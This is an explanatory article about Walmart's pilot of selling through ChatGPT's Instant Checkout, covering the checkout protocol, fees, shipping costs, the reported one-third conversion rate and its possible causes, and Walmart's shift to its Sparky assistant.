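# Walmart's exit from ChatGPT Instant Checkout and its move to the Sparky assistant

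## Shopping by chatbot before Instant Checkout

In November 2025 Walmart, the largest retailer in the United States, began selling about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout, a feature that let people buy from a shop without leaving OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. In March 2026 Daniel Danker, the executive who runs Walmart's AI products, disclosed that the conversion rate inside the chat had been one third of the rate when shoppers clicked through to Walmart's website. According to Search Engine Land, Danker called the experience "unsatisfying" and confirmed that Walmart was moving away from it. Walmart instead put its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and was to add it to Google's Gemini later. OpenAI had already pulled back from running its own checkout, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). The industry calls this kind of selling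 agentic commerce, meaning shopping in which an AI system does some of the finding, choosing or buying for a person.

### The stages of an online sale

An online purchase begins with discovery, when the shopper learns that a product exists from a search engine, an advertisement or a chatbot. The product page then shows photographs, the price, reviews and the delivery date. The shopper adds items to a cart while continuing to look. At checkout, the shopper enters an address, picks a delivery slot and sees the total. The retailer then sends the card details to a payment processor, which asks the shopper's bank to approve the charge. Delivery comes last, along with any returns and complaints. On an ordinary shopping website, one retailer runs everything after discovery. Instant Checkout moved the product page and the "buy" button into another company's software, and much of the later disagreement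 is about who should run those middle stages.

People drop out at every stage, and the usual measure of how many stay is the conversion rate, which is the share of people shown a product, or visiting a shop, who go on to buy. The rate can vary greatly depending on which group is counted. Suppose a chatbot shows a kettle to 1,000 people, 100 of them follow a link to the shop, and 5 buy it. The conversion rate is 5% among visitors to the shop and 0.5% among people who saw the kettle.

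The link in that example is a click-out, a link in a chatbot's answer that takes the shopper to the merchant's own site to buy. People who click out have already shown some interest, so they don't represent everyone who saw the product. Retailers also watch basket size, which is how much a customer buys in one order, measured in items or money. Sending a van with one tube of toothpaste costs nearly as much as sending it with a week's groceries, so a sale of a single cheap item may be worth very little to a retailer like Walmart.

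A payment token is a restricted substitute for a card number that lets a payment go through without revealing the card. OpenAI's design, described in *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), limited each token to a particular merchant and amount, so a thief who copied one could do little with it. The merchant of record is the party that legally sells to the customer, takes the payment and is responsible for refunds. The shop remained the merchant of record under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the open standard from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe on which Instant Checkout ran.

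OpenAI promised shoppers that it would pass on only the information a merchant needed to complete the order. That rule is sensible for privacy, but it limits what a retailer learns as the merchant of record. A retailer that sells a kettle this way learns who bought it and where to send it, but not what the buyer asked for or which other kettles the buyer turned down. On its own website, the retailer can record all of that.

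### OpenAI looks for a share of the sale

OpenAI added product results to ChatGPT on 28 April 2025. Someone who asked about coffee makers or office chairs now got recommendations with links to buy them, and SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT goes after Google in online shopping* (2025) reported that the update went to all users, signed in or not. The feature first covered fashion, beauty, home goods and electronics, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI adds shopping features to ChatGPT Search*. ChatGPT chose products based on the wording of the question and, in some cases, what it had stored about the user. Search Engine Land's *How ChatGPT search ranks products and merchants* gives an example from OpenAI's documentation in which a user asks for funny dog costumes and ChatGPT may take into account a stored note that the user dislikes clowns.

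Shoppers made all of these purchases by clicking through to retailers' sites, because ChatGPT could not complete a transaction itself. OpenAI took no payment for placement and no commission on sales. Adam Fry, who led the search product, stressed that ChatGPT's results, unlike Google Shopping's, "are not sponsored", TechSpot reported.

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a way to make money from shopping by chatbot. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer argued that a consumer product with ChatGPT's reach should carry advertising. Altman was reluctant but did not rule it out, and he offered an alternative. Many people were using Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that reads many web pages and writes up what it finds, to decide what to buy. Altman said OpenAI would never take money to change a product's placement, but might charge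 an affiliate fee of about 2% when someone bought a product the tool had found.

Websites have long earned affiliate commissions without running a checkout, by linking to merchants who track the resulting sales. But a company that wants a cut of each sale is better placed if the sale happens inside its own product, where it can count the orders itself and the shopper is less likely to leave and buy elsewhere. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was building a checkout into ChatGPT and that merchants would pay a commission on the orders. It also reported that OpenAI and Shopify, whose software runs the online shops of many smaller brands, were showing early versions to those brands and discussing terms. OpenAI declined to comment, according to *OpenAI working on payment checkout system within ChatGPT*, Deccan Herald's account of the FT report.

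Retail TouchPoints' *OpenAI, Shopify Reportedly Working on ChatGPT Checkout Integration* (2025), citing the Financial Times, described the project as largely a way to earn money from ChatGPT's huge number of free users. OpenAI needed the income because it had lost about $5 billion in 2024, even though its annualized revenue rose from $5.5 billion in December 2024 to $10 billion in June 2025.

### Walmart prepares for other companies' agents

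Walmart had its own reasons to want a place in ChatGPT. It aimed to get half of its sales from online orders within five years, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Amps Up Agentic AI Saying ‘Customers Are Ready’*, which drew on a July 2025 Reuters report. Digital Commerce 360, a trade publication that ranks online retailers, projected Walmart's 2025 online sales at about $154 billion. The company's total revenue in its 2025 fiscal year was $681 billion, which puts the online share somewhere under a quarter, although the two figures cover different periods.

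On 29 May 2025, Walmart (2025) published a statement, *Inside Walmart's Strategy for Building an Agentic Future*, with a section on personal shopping agents, which are AI systems that buy on a particular person's behalf. The company was lukewarm about the agents then available, writing that using one was like a sophisticated web search with automated purchasing attached.

Walmart thought two things had to change. Customers would have to train their agents by giving them budgets, preferred brands, sizes, colours and favourite stores, and by correcting them over time. Retailers and AI companies would also have to build connections so that a customer's agent could send the customer's request to the retailer's agents. Walmart's agents would then check whether the shop could meet the request and help with the purchase. Instant Checkout was simpler. ChatGPT sent an order to the merchant's systems,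 which accepted or declined it, and no Walmart assistant took part in the chat. The arrangement that replaced it in 2026, with Sparky inside ChatGPT, is closer to the plan of May 2025, so it is hard to see the change as only a reaction to one bad number.

Walmart expected agents to be most useful at first for essentials, because people buy them at regular intervals. Customers were already using generative AI to research products, and an agent could do the same research and then act on it. The company wrote that it was still weighing which actions an agent could take alone and which needed a person's approval.

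A photograph that would sway a human shopper may have no effect on an agent, so Walmart expected to see advertising made for agents and a version of search-engine optimisation (the craft of getting a page to rank well in search results) aimed at them. Hari Vasudev, the chief technology officer of Walmart's US business, had told the Wall Street Journal two weeks earlier that "advertising will have to evolve" (Bousquette, *Walmart Is Preparing to Welcome Its Next Customer*, 2025). The trade site TechSpot, picking up the Journal's article, imagined a user telling OpenAI's Operator, an agent that could use a web browser, to restock the pantry. Operator would compare the options, choose and pay, and the shopper would never see Walmart's home page, suggestions or advertisements.

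### Sparky and the "super agents"

Walmart launched its own assistant, Sparky, in early June 2025, the week after the May statement. Customers opened it in the Walmart app with a smiling "Ask Sparky" button, and it covered every category Walmart sold. It could find items, summarize a product's reviews, explain a feature or compare two models. It could also use information from outside Walmart. Walmart's *The Future of Shopping Is Agentic. Meet Sparky* (2025) gives the examples of a customer who asks which sports teams are playing that night and gets help finding the right jersey, and one who checks the weather at the beach and gets a suitable outfit.

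The word "agentic" in that title overstated what Sparky could do in June 2025, when it gave advice and customers did the buying. Walmart promised that Sparky would "soon" reorder household goods automatically, book services and understand images, audio and video. Its longer-term plans included suggesting a week of dinners with the ingredients already in the basket, or giving repair instructions for a leaking tap with the tools on order for the same day. Mohanbir Sawhney of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management later wrote a teaching case on the launch, in which Sparky takes a goal such as hosting a cookout and plans and acts to meet it. That is a fair account of Walmart's ambition, but Sawhney's interpretation of its motive is probably more useful. He saw the launch as a bet that an assistant could replace keyword search, strengthen customers' loyalty and open new ways of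 making money. All three depend on customers using Walmart's assistant rather than another company's.

In July Sparky became one of four "super agents". Suresh Kumar, Walmart's chief technology officer, explained why in Walmart's *All in on Agents*. Teams across the company had been building agents quickly and staff liked using them, but the many separate tools could overwhelm and confuse users. Walmart would therefore give each group of users a single point of entry, with the specialised agents working behind it. Customers got Sparky, and store and office staff got an "associate" agent for tasks involving information such as schedules and sales data. Suppliers, outside sellers and advertisers got Marty, for managing orders and campaigns, and the company's software developers got a fourth agent for testing and launching code.

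Reporters saw the four super agents at an event in New York on 23 July. Del Rey (2025), in *Walmart—yes, Walmart—says AI agents are its future*, compared them to managers who pass each task to the right specialist. At the time, Sparky answered questions and made suggestions. Later, it would draw up an order of weekly essentials based on a customer's habits and place it once the customer approved. Some of the other agents were already live, and others were still to come. "It's not vaporware," one executive said, using a term for products that exist only in announcements. The next day Walmart announced that it had hired Danker, previously chief product officer at the grocery delivery company Instacart, to lead product and design across the company and speed up its work on AI.

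At that event, Del Rey asked whether Walmart would let shopping agents from companies like OpenAI or the AI search company Perplexity buy from it at all. Vasudev said the engineers were building a way for agents to do so and keeping it as open as they could. Others would decide whether Walmart used it with a given AI company, he said, and their decision would depend on "the economics and the business model and the relationships".

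How much Walmart gains from chatbot sales depends partly on whether they are new. It gains a customer when someone who never shops there buys a tent through ChatGPT, but it gains nothing, and may owe a fee, when a regular customer uses ChatGPT to buy detergent she would otherwise have ordered in Walmart's app. At an investor conference in March 2026, Danker still called whether the sales are new one of the big questions and said he thought both cases happen, according to Digital Commerce 360.

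The clearest list of what Walmart wanted to keep in its relationships with customers comes from its plan with Google for Gemini, which Walmart (2026) announced on 11 January. Walmart would build the shopping experience in Gemini. Customers who linked their accounts would get suggestions based on their past purchases, online and in stores. Their new purchases would be added to whatever was already in their Walmart basket, and they would keep the benefits of Walmart+, the company's paid membership. Walmart drew up that list two months into the ChatGPT pilot, so the pilot may have influenced it, but these features were already ordinary parts of how the company sold to its members.

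On 14 October 2025, Walmart (2025) announced that its customers would soon be able to buy through ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, which had opened about two weeks earlier with sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy. Doug McMillon, then chief executive, said that something better would soon replace the search bar and its long list of results, and that Walmart would get there both with Sparky and through partners such as OpenAI. In November, McMillon called agentic commerce an important channel for growth, though one of several, and said that the OpenAI partnership "starts relatively simplistically with the checkout process" and would become more immersive and better connected later (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

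## How Instant Checkout worked and what Walmart sold through it

On 29 September 2025, OpenAI added a "Buy" button to some products ChatGPT recommended. Shoppers could tap it to confirm the order, delivery address and payment inside the chat, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025). OpenAI counted more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users and opened the feature to those in the United States, on both free and paid accounts.

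Instant Checkout launched with a small choice of shops, including US sellers on Etsy. OpenAI promised that more than a million Shopify merchants, including Glossier, Skims, Spanx and Vuori, would follow soon. In January 2026, Shopify was still preparing to turn on sales through chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*. By then Walmart had been selling through ChatGPT for about two months.

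Stripe, which had handled payments for ChatGPT subscriptions since 2023, supplied the payment form that appeared in the chat. On the same day, Stripe and OpenAI published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), the standard behind the feature. Stripe argued that a shared standard would save shops a lot of work because they could not realistically maintain a separate connection to every AI agent. OpenAI told merchants who already used Stripe that they could accept payments from agents with as little as one line of code, but they still had to supply a product file and build a checkout connection.

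An agent such as OpenAI's Operator buys things by using a shop's web pages as a person would. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), the agent and the shop instead exchange structured messages, which the protocol's *Documentation* presents as more predictable. Anyone may build with the protocol, but a merchant needed OpenAI's approval to sell through Instant Checkout. Meta has since joined the project, and Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now lists it as a creator alongside Stripe and OpenAI. Google and several retailers released their own standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, in January 2026.

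### What Walmart promised in October 2025

Walmart's announcement of 14 October described more than Instant Checkout could do. Walmart told customers they would be able to plan meals, restock essentials or discover new products, and "simply chat and buy". Axios' *Walmart taps OpenAI for "AI-first" shopping through ChatGPT* gave the examples of planning a weeknight taco dinner and reordering household staples, each followed by one-step checkout. A taco dinner needs tortillas, meat, cheese and salsa, but Instant Checkout sold only one item per purchase. OpenAI had promised on launch day that multi-item baskets would come next, so Walmart may have been describing the product it expected to have soon.

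The first version of Walmart's Instant Checkout offering left out fresh food, Walmart told Bloomberg, according to *Walmart inks partnership with OpenAI to sell products through ChatGPT* from the market research firm EMARKETER. Shoppers would be able to buy clothes, packaged food, entertainment and other goods, including items from outside sellers on Walmart's website. EMARKETER also reported that ChatGPT would link automatically to customers' accounts at Walmart and at Sam's Club, its membership warehouse chain. Retail TouchPoints' *Walmart Becomes Latest Retailer to Join ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2025) gave the start date only as later that fall.

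Brad Jashinsky, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told the trade publication CX Dive in November that the partnership was a good way to reach people who ask ChatGPT for shopping advice and might not be considering Walmart. He thought this was especially true for more expensive items. Expensive products take more research than toothpaste does, so a chatbot can help more with them. But they may also be the products people most want to see on the retailer's own page before paying.

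The exact day sales began is uncertain. Grocery Dive put it about a month after Instant Checkout's launch, which would mean the end of October or the start of November, and other reports give November. On 20 November, McMillon still used the future tense, telling investors in Walmart's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the partnership "will allow" customers to buy from Walmart and Sam's Club through ChatGPT.

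### One purchase, from product feed to refund

OpenAI's developer documentation sets out the same steps for every merchant. Suppose a shopper asks ChatGPT for a cordless drill and chooses one for $40.

The merchant must first give OpenAI a product feed, a structured file of the goods it wants ChatGPT to show. *Agentic Commerce*, OpenAI's full guide for developers, requires the feed to include identifiers, descriptions, prices and stock levels. OpenAI recommends sending the whole catalogue once a day and changes in between, and tells merchants that reviews and good images can improve a product's ranking. OpenAI holds a copy of the catalogue, but the merchant is responsible for its contents and, under OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, for mistakes by any contractor that sends the feed on its behalf. If a merchant lists a banned product, such as alcohol, weapons or prescription medicine,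 OpenAI can remove it or ban the seller.

When the shopper asks for a drill, ChatGPT chooses which drills to show. OpenAI promised that products with a Buy button would get no preference, but when several merchants sold the same drill, ChatGPT took into account whether each merchant offered Instant Checkout, along with price, stock, quality and whether the merchant was the main seller. A retailer that stocks the same branded goods as its competitors therefore had a reason to join even if it expected few sales. Only OpenAI holds any data about the shopper at this stage. A bad recommendation is OpenAI's mistake, but the merchant bears the cost if the shopper returns the drill.

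Once the shopper picks a drill, ChatGPT asks the merchant's system to open a checkout session, a temporary record of the purchase. The request contains the product's identifier and quantity, plus the delivery address if ChatGPT already has one. The merchant's system replies with the price, tax, delivery options and total, which ChatGPT displays. These figures override the ones in the feed. If the drill has sold out since the merchant sent its daily file, the system returns an out-of-stock error and the sale stops. The merchant is responsible for keeping stock and prices accurate at this step too.

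The shopper can then enter an address or ask for faster delivery. ChatGPT sends each change to the merchant, which calculates a new total. In an example accompanying OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, a $3 item costs $4.30 with tax and standard delivery to San Francisco, and $8.30 with express delivery. Each session allows one address and one delivery choice. According to OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production*, a retailer that needs to split an order into several shipments has to combine them into a single option for the buyer. At this point, both OpenAI and the merchant have the shopper's address. The merchant's systems hold the working record of the purchase, so a wrong delivery charge or tax bill is the merchant's error.

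The shopper checks the total and taps "Buy". ChatGPT collects the payment details, or uses the card on file if the shopper pays for a ChatGPT subscription. OpenAI is responsible for showing the merchant's total correctly and for getting the shopper's consent, because the merchant has no contact with the shopper at this point.

OpenAI normally sends the card number to the merchant's payment processor rather than to the merchant. It also sends limits that restrict the card's use to one payment to one merchant, for one checkout session, up to a maximum amount and before an expiry time. The processor stores the card and returns a payment token, which OpenAI passes to the merchant. Stripe issued the first of these tokens, but merchants with another processor did not have to switch. OpenAI and the processor hold the card data and must protect it. The largest merchants may use their own secure card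 storage instead of a processor's, in which case they receive the card details and become responsible for protecting them.

The merchant now has the token and a request to complete the order. It runs its own fraud checks, decides whether to accept the order, and charges the card. It then creates an order with a number and a web page where the customer can follow it. If the bank refuses the charge, the merchant returns a payment-declined error and ChatGPT tells the shopper. If the connection drops, ChatGPT could send the same request twice. To keep the merchant from shipping the order twice, each request carries a unique key, and the merchant's system has to answer a repeated request with the original result. OpenAI required merchants to demonstrate this in testing before they went live.

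After that the merchant treats the order like any other. Its name appears on the customer's card statement. It ships the drill, handles complaints and returns, and updates ChatGPT when it ships, cancels or refunds the order. It also deals with chargebacks, in which a customer disputes a payment and the bank takes the money back from the seller. Chargebacks are the least comfortable part of the design for a merchant, because it is responsible for payments by people it has never dealt with directly. OpenAI reduces the risk somewhat by sending the payment processor warning signs, such as that someone appears to be testing stolen cards.

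### The commission

OpenAI said only that merchants would pay "a small fee" on completed purchases and that shoppers would pay nothing extra. In January 2026, a Shopify spokesperson told The Information that Shopify merchants would pay OpenAI 4% of each sale, PYMNTS reported. That is twice the roughly 2% affiliate fee Sam Altman had suggested the previous March.

OpenAI confirmed the 4% fee to the research firm Forrester. Forrester's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce* added the card-processing charge, which for Shopify merchants is commonly 2.9% of the price plus 30 cents per order. At those rates, a merchant pays $3.06 in fees on the $40 drill, or 7.7% of the price. On a $15 item, the fees come to $1.34, or 8.9%, because the fixed 30 cents is a larger share of a small order.

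Merchants could opt out of selling through ChatGPT. Retail Brew's *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee if customers buy* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot charged no such fee at the time. Forrester could not establish whether merchants outside Shopify paid the same 4%. Walmart's rate is not public. A company of its size could probably negotiate better terms than a small shop, so the Shopify figure is at most a rough guide to what Walmart paid.

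### Walmart's products, one at a time

*Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that Walmart offered about 200,000 products in the chat, a small part of its range. In 2017, the company already had free two-day shipping on more than two million items. For other products, ChatGPT could still send people to Walmart's website through a link.

Walmart knew in advance that some goods were poorly suited to single-item checkout. PPC Land, a news site for marketers, gives the example of a television. On its own website, a retailer can remind the buyer to add an HDMI cable, which connects the television to other devices. Someone who buys only the television in a chat may discover that they need the cable when they try to set up the television. The retailer loses the cable sale, and the customer is annoyed with the retailer.

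The one-item limit came from ChatGPT, not the protocol. ACP's checkout session request lists items and their quantities, so a merchant's system could have received a whole basket. Mixed Walmart baskets might still have been awkward because a session allowed only one delivery choice, while packaged food from a nearby store and a lamp from a marketplace seller would normally arrive separately.

Purchases in ChatGPT were also separate from the customer's Walmart cart. Someone with detergent and cereal in the Walmart app could not add a phone charger to them from the chat and had to order it separately. When Danker explained the low conversion rate in March 2026, he described shoppers who feared "that they're going to receive five boxes" when they wanted everything in one, PPC Land reported.

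### Three $15 items

The separate orders could add to customers' delivery charges. Walmart lowered its minimum for free home shipping from $50 to $35 (Walmart, 2017), and the minimum was still $35 in March 2026, according to *Walmart free shipping*, a guide from the coupon site DontPayFull. DontPayFull puts the charge on smaller orders at around $6.99 for customers without a Walmart+ membership, though it can vary with the item and destination.

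Suppose a customer without a membership wants three different $15 items, all sold and shipped by Walmart. If the customer buys them one at a time, each order is $20 below the $35 minimum for free shipping, so the customer pays the shipping charge three times. A single order for all three would total $45 and ship free.

| | Three separate purchases | One basket |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and card payments | 3 | 1 |
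| Price of the goods | $45.00 | $45.00 |
| Shipping, no membership | $20.97 | $0 |
| Total before tax, no membership | $65.97 | $45.00 |
| Shipping, Walmart+ member | $0 | $0 |
| Parcels | Up to 3 | 1, if the items ship together |

The customer who buys separately pays 47% more for the same goods. Few people would do this, since ChatGPT shows the delivery charge before they confirm. They would more likely give up after seeing the first total, $21.99 for a $15 item, or go to Walmart's website and fill a basket there. A customer who wants only one $15 item would pay the same charge on the website, but Walmart can suggest something else there to bring the order up to $35.

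Walmart+ members avoid the charge because Walmart (2020) removed the shipping minimum for them. If Walmart's system recognised the customer as a member, three separate orders would cost the customer nothing extra, and Walmart would pay to pack and send up to three parcels for $45 of goods. ACP's buyer record has fields for a name, an email address and a phone number but none for a membership, so Walmart would have had to recognise members through the account link that EMARKETER described or by matching the email address.

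Delivery charges work differently for marketplace items and for groceries delivered from a store. Marketplace sellers set their own shipping charges, and three items from three sellers would probably come in three parcels even if ordered together. For groceries, members pay a $6.99 fee on orders under $35, according to McMahon, who writes for the shopping-advice site The Krazy Coupon Lady. A member who had three $15 packs of coffee delivered from a store in three separate orders would pay $20.97 in fees, the same as the customer without a membership.

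### What people bought

PPC Land reported that the items that sold well in ChatGPT tended to cost enough to avoid the charges for shipping and small baskets. The $40 drill would avoid those charges, but a $15 box of screws would not. Automotive goods, beauty, home management, hardware and tools made up more than half of Instant Checkout orders. Their share of revenue could have been smaller if shoppers made a few expensive purchases in other categories.

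Vitamin and protein supplements were among the top sellers, particularly with people who had asked ChatGPT about GLP-1 drugs, a class of weight-loss medicines. ChatGPT had advised these users to get more nutrients, which led them to the supplements. Many of them had presumably not planned to shop at Walmart, or to shop at all. Protein powder is also easy to buy by itself because it needs no accessories and doesn't have to match anything else in the cart.

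## The conversion figure Walmart disclosed in March 2026

Danker gave the figure to WIRED, which published it on 18 March 2026. Products that shoppers could buy inside ChatGPT converted at one third the rate of products that shoppers had to click through to Walmart's website to buy. Some outlets, including Axios, reported the same figure as "three times lower". PPC Land called it one of the first hard performance disclosures from a major retailer about selling through AI.

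Walmart published the ratio without the two conversion rates behind it, which could have been 1% and 3% or 0.1% and 0.3%. It also did not say how many shoppers and orders the figure covered, which months it came from, or whether it was adjusted for product type or price. A ratio based on 60 orders would deserve much less weight than one based on 60,000. Danker was responsible for Sparky, which was about to replace Instant Checkout, so Walmart had some reason to pick a number that favoured the change.

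Walmart has not explained whom it counted when calculating the conversion rates. A sale inside the chat involves no visit to Walmart's website, so the obvious group to count is everyone who saw the product. For click-outs, retailers usually count only visitors to their website. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people see a product with a Buy button and 10 buy it, while another 1,000 see a product with a link, 200 follow it and 6 buy. The conversion rate is 1% in the chat and 3% among website visitors, yet the Buy button produced more orders. Walmart could see its own order counts and dropped the feature anyway, so the choice of whom to count probably does not explain the whole gap in conversion rates, but nothing Walmart has published rules that out.

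### Different products in the two groups

Even if Walmart counted both groups in the same way, they contained different products. About 200,000 products had a Buy button, and the rest of what ChatGPT showed from Walmart, including fresh food, needed a click-out. Someone who asks for a particular brand of nappies is closer to buying than someone who asks about back pain and is shown a heating pad. The group with more shoppers who have nearly decided to buy will convert better, even if the checkout makes no difference.

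The table uses invented numbers to show how large this effect could be. In it, planned purchases convert at 4% and casual ones at 0.5%, whichever checkout is used.

| Invented example | In-chat products | Click-out products |
|---|---|---|
| Views by people planning to buy | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Views by casual shoppers | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Orders from planned views (4%) | 40 | 200 |
| Orders from casual views (0.5%) | 30 | 10 |
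| Total orders | 70 | 210 |
| Conversion rate per view | 1% | 3% |

The click-out products convert three times as well, even though every shopper in the example would have behaved the same with either checkout. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that something other than the checkout differs between the groups and also affects sales. Goodwin overlooked it in *Walmart says ChatGPT checkout converted 3x worse than its own website* when he wrote that moving checkout into the chat "reduced conversion rates by about 66%". That would follow only if the two groups were alike in everything but the checkout.

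The mix of products could also have made Instant Checkout look better than it was. Walmart knew that a television was awkward to sell by itself. If it put the products that were easiest to sell in the chat and left the awkward ones to its website, the in-chat products should have had the higher conversion rate, and the checkout itself reduced conversion by more than a factor of three.

### A test that would settle it

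A randomised experiment would separate the effect of the checkout from the effect of the products. OpenAI and Walmart would choose one set of products and, the first time ChatGPT was about to show a user one of them, randomly assign that user to see either a Buy button or a link to Walmart's website. Each user would keep the same version throughout, and price, delivery terms and the product's position in the answer would be the same for both groups. The groups would then have nearly the same proportion of planned and casual shoppers, so any difference in sales beyond chance would come from the checkout.

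The companies would have to count everyone who saw a product, including those who never tapped it. They should also count purchases made by other routes over the following week or so, since someone might see a drill in ChatGPT on Thursday and buy it in Walmart's app on Saturday. Matching ChatGPT users to Walmart customers to track those purchases is probably the hardest part of the test because of privacy. Total spending matters too, since a person who clicks out to buy one drill may buy other things as well.

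The test would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between conversion rates of 1% and 3% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 1% and 1.2% would take about 43,000 in each. The companies could add groups to test particular explanations, for example by giving some shoppers free shipping and letting others add the product to their existing Walmart cart. Neither company has published such a test.

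### What people bought and who was new

The sales data from the pilot have the same gap. Five categories, including beauty and tools, made up more than half of Instant Checkout orders, but Walmart has not disclosed how many of the 200,000 products were in those categories or how often ChatGPT showed them. If they received 70% of the views, a 55% share of orders would mean they sold less per view than the other categories.

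Two weeks before the conversion figure came out, Danker said that vitamin and protein supplements were the two items people bought most from Walmart on ChatGPT. His remarks, made on 4 March, are in Walmart's transcript, *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026* (2026). He guessed that the conversation behind these purchases "probably began with" someone who had just started taking a GLP-1 drug and wanted advice, and that ChatGPT would have covered sleep, exercise and diet before protein.

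PPC Land later reported the connection to GLP-1 questions as fact. Walmart may have learned more by then, but OpenAI had promised to pass merchants only what they needed to complete an order, which would not ordinarily include the conversation. The explanation is plausible, but Walmart has released no evidence for it.

Sources also disagree about which product these sales came through. Digital Commerce 360 credited them to Sparky inside ChatGPT, and Danker told the conference that Walmart had "recently launched Sparky inside of ChatGPT" just before he named the supplements. But a few minutes later he described what shoppers could see at the time as "native checkout", in which they bought a product without visiting Walmart. He expected Sparky to replace it within a month. PPC Land lists the supplements among the top sellers in Instant Checkout and dates Sparky's arrival in ChatGPT to the week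 of 25 March. The sales therefore almost certainly came through Instant Checkout, perhaps with some click-outs included, and Danker seems to have used Sparky's name loosely.

Danker compared these purchases with those made in Walmart's app, where the top items bought through the search box were bananas, bread, milk and eggs. People using Sparky in the app also bought phone chargers and tyres, which are hard to search for without knowing the right size or model. He concluded that sales in ChatGPT added to Walmart's business because they began in conversations that weren't about shopping. The contrast suggests that ChatGPT reached people at different moments, but it doesn't establish that the sales were extra, because someone who bought protein powder in ChatGPT might otherwise have bought it at a Walmart store.

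ChatGPT brought Walmart new customers at about twice the rate of search engines. Danker said this was partly because heavy ChatGPT users tend not to be typical Walmart customers, according to PPC Land. The figure covers ChatGPT as a whole, so it is not evidence that Instant Checkout worked better than click-outs.

"Rate" here probably means the share of arriving customers who were new, so the number of new customers from ChatGPT could still be small. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) found that Google's unpaid search results sent shops about 200 times as many visitors as ChatGPT did in mid-2025. If Walmart had the same ratio and both kinds of visitor were equally likely to buy, search would still have brought it about 100 times as many new customers, even at half the rate.

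### Possible reasons for the gap

Danker said shoppers did not want an order separate from their Walmart cart, which many of them fill over several days. If this was the main problem, people with a half-full cart should have converted especially badly in the chat, while first-time customers, who had no cart, should have shown little or no gap. Walmart could presumably check this but has published neither group's conversion rate. Danker's explanation is still the most convincing one for regular customers, because it comes from the company that saw the orders and fits how those customers already shopped.

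Shipping fees are a closely related possible explanation, and the products that sold well tended to cost enough to avoid them. But Walmart's website charges the same fee on a single cheap item, so fees can explain a difference between the two checkouts only if enough website shoppers reach the $35 minimum by adding other products or already having them in their carts.

Walmart+ members don't face that minimum, and Danker told the Morgan Stanley audience that most of Walmart's orders come from members. ChatGPT's shoppers were more often new to Walmart, so fewer of them probably had a membership. Walmart could test the effect by comparing conversion for similar products priced at $30 and $40. If conversion jumped for products above $35 in the chat but not on the website, that would point to the fees.

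PPC Land offered another explanation, its own inference that shoppers trusted payment inside the chat less than Walmart's own checkout. Survey results on the subject vary widely. Amazon Digest's *Agentic commerce is real* cites a survey by the consulting firm Bain in which 24% of US consumers were comfortable using AI to make a purchase, and one two months later by the marketing software company Omnisend in which 80% of US shoppers were open to AI handling the final transaction. People can be open to something without being comfortable with it, and neither survey measured actual payments.

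Adobe's *AI Traffic Trends Report* (2026) has a more useful result. In its July 2026 survey of more than 5,000 Americans, 66% said they visit a brand's website to verify an AI recommendation. Those people may be willing to give ChatGPT a card number, but once they are on the brand's website, they may as well buy the product there.

PPC Land also pointed to Meta, which by August 2025 had phased out checkout inside Facebook and Instagram and sent shoppers back to merchants' websites. Meta said it did this to give businesses more control, so the comparison is better evidence about what merchants want than about whether shoppers trust a chatbot. Instant Checkout probably lost some sales to distrust, but there is less direct evidence for this than for the problem of separate orders.

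The difference in products probably also lowered the in-chat conversion rate relative to the click-out rate. If Danker's guess about the supplements is right, ChatGPT showed them to many people who had asked a health question and had no plan to shop. Fresh food was available only by click-out, and weekly grocery orders are highly planned purchases.

However, the mix must be very uneven to produce a threefold gap. In the invented example, people planning to buy account for 71% of the click-out views and only 14% of the in-chat views. If the shares were 50% and 30%, the conversion rates would be 2.25% and 1.55%, and click-outs would convert only about one and a half times as well. The products probably explain part of Walmart's gap and the checkout much of the rest, but the published data do not show how much each contributed.

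### Lipsman's objections

PPC Land connected the figure to warnings from Andrew Lipsman, an independent retail advertising analyst. His October 2025 essay in Media, Ads & Commerce, *Agentic Commerce is a Collective Hallucination*, gave eight reasons to doubt that people would let AI agents handle an entire purchase for them. According to PPC Land's *Skepticism grows over AI shopping agents as ChatGPT checkout launches*, Lipsman wrote that Instant Checkout "isn't really agentic commerce" because a person still has to approve the order.

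Several of his objections therefore do not apply to Walmart's pilot. For example, he argued that shoppers want to see their options before they decide, and recalled that fewer than 1% of Google's users had pressed "I'm Feeling Lucky", the button that skips the search results and opens the top one. But ChatGPT did show users the products and let them choose.

Lipsman also listed conditions that would all have to hold for an agent's purchase to succeed, with a rough probability for each. For example, he gave a 50% chance that a shopper would trust an agent with financial information and a 25% chance that the shopper would accept a product without inspecting it. Multiplying the eight estimates that PPC Land reports gives about 0.15%, or roughly one purchase in 700.

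That calculation treats the conditions as independent, which they aren't. Shoppers who trust an agent with a credit card are also more likely to know how to use the agent and to let it spend money. If the same half of shoppers met all three of the 50% conditions, the result would be four times as high. Lipsman invited readers to use their own numbers and cared more about how many conditions there were. Even so, an average over all shoppers is a poor guide to how often an agent succeeds for the people who choose to use one.

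The essay's remark about checkout inside social networks fits the pilot much better. Lipsman wrote that it had struggled because people would rather deal with the retailer directly and don't trust the networks with their payment details. He published this before Walmart had sold anything through ChatGPT. His reasoning would predict the low conversion rate, but so would an explanation based only on shipping fees.

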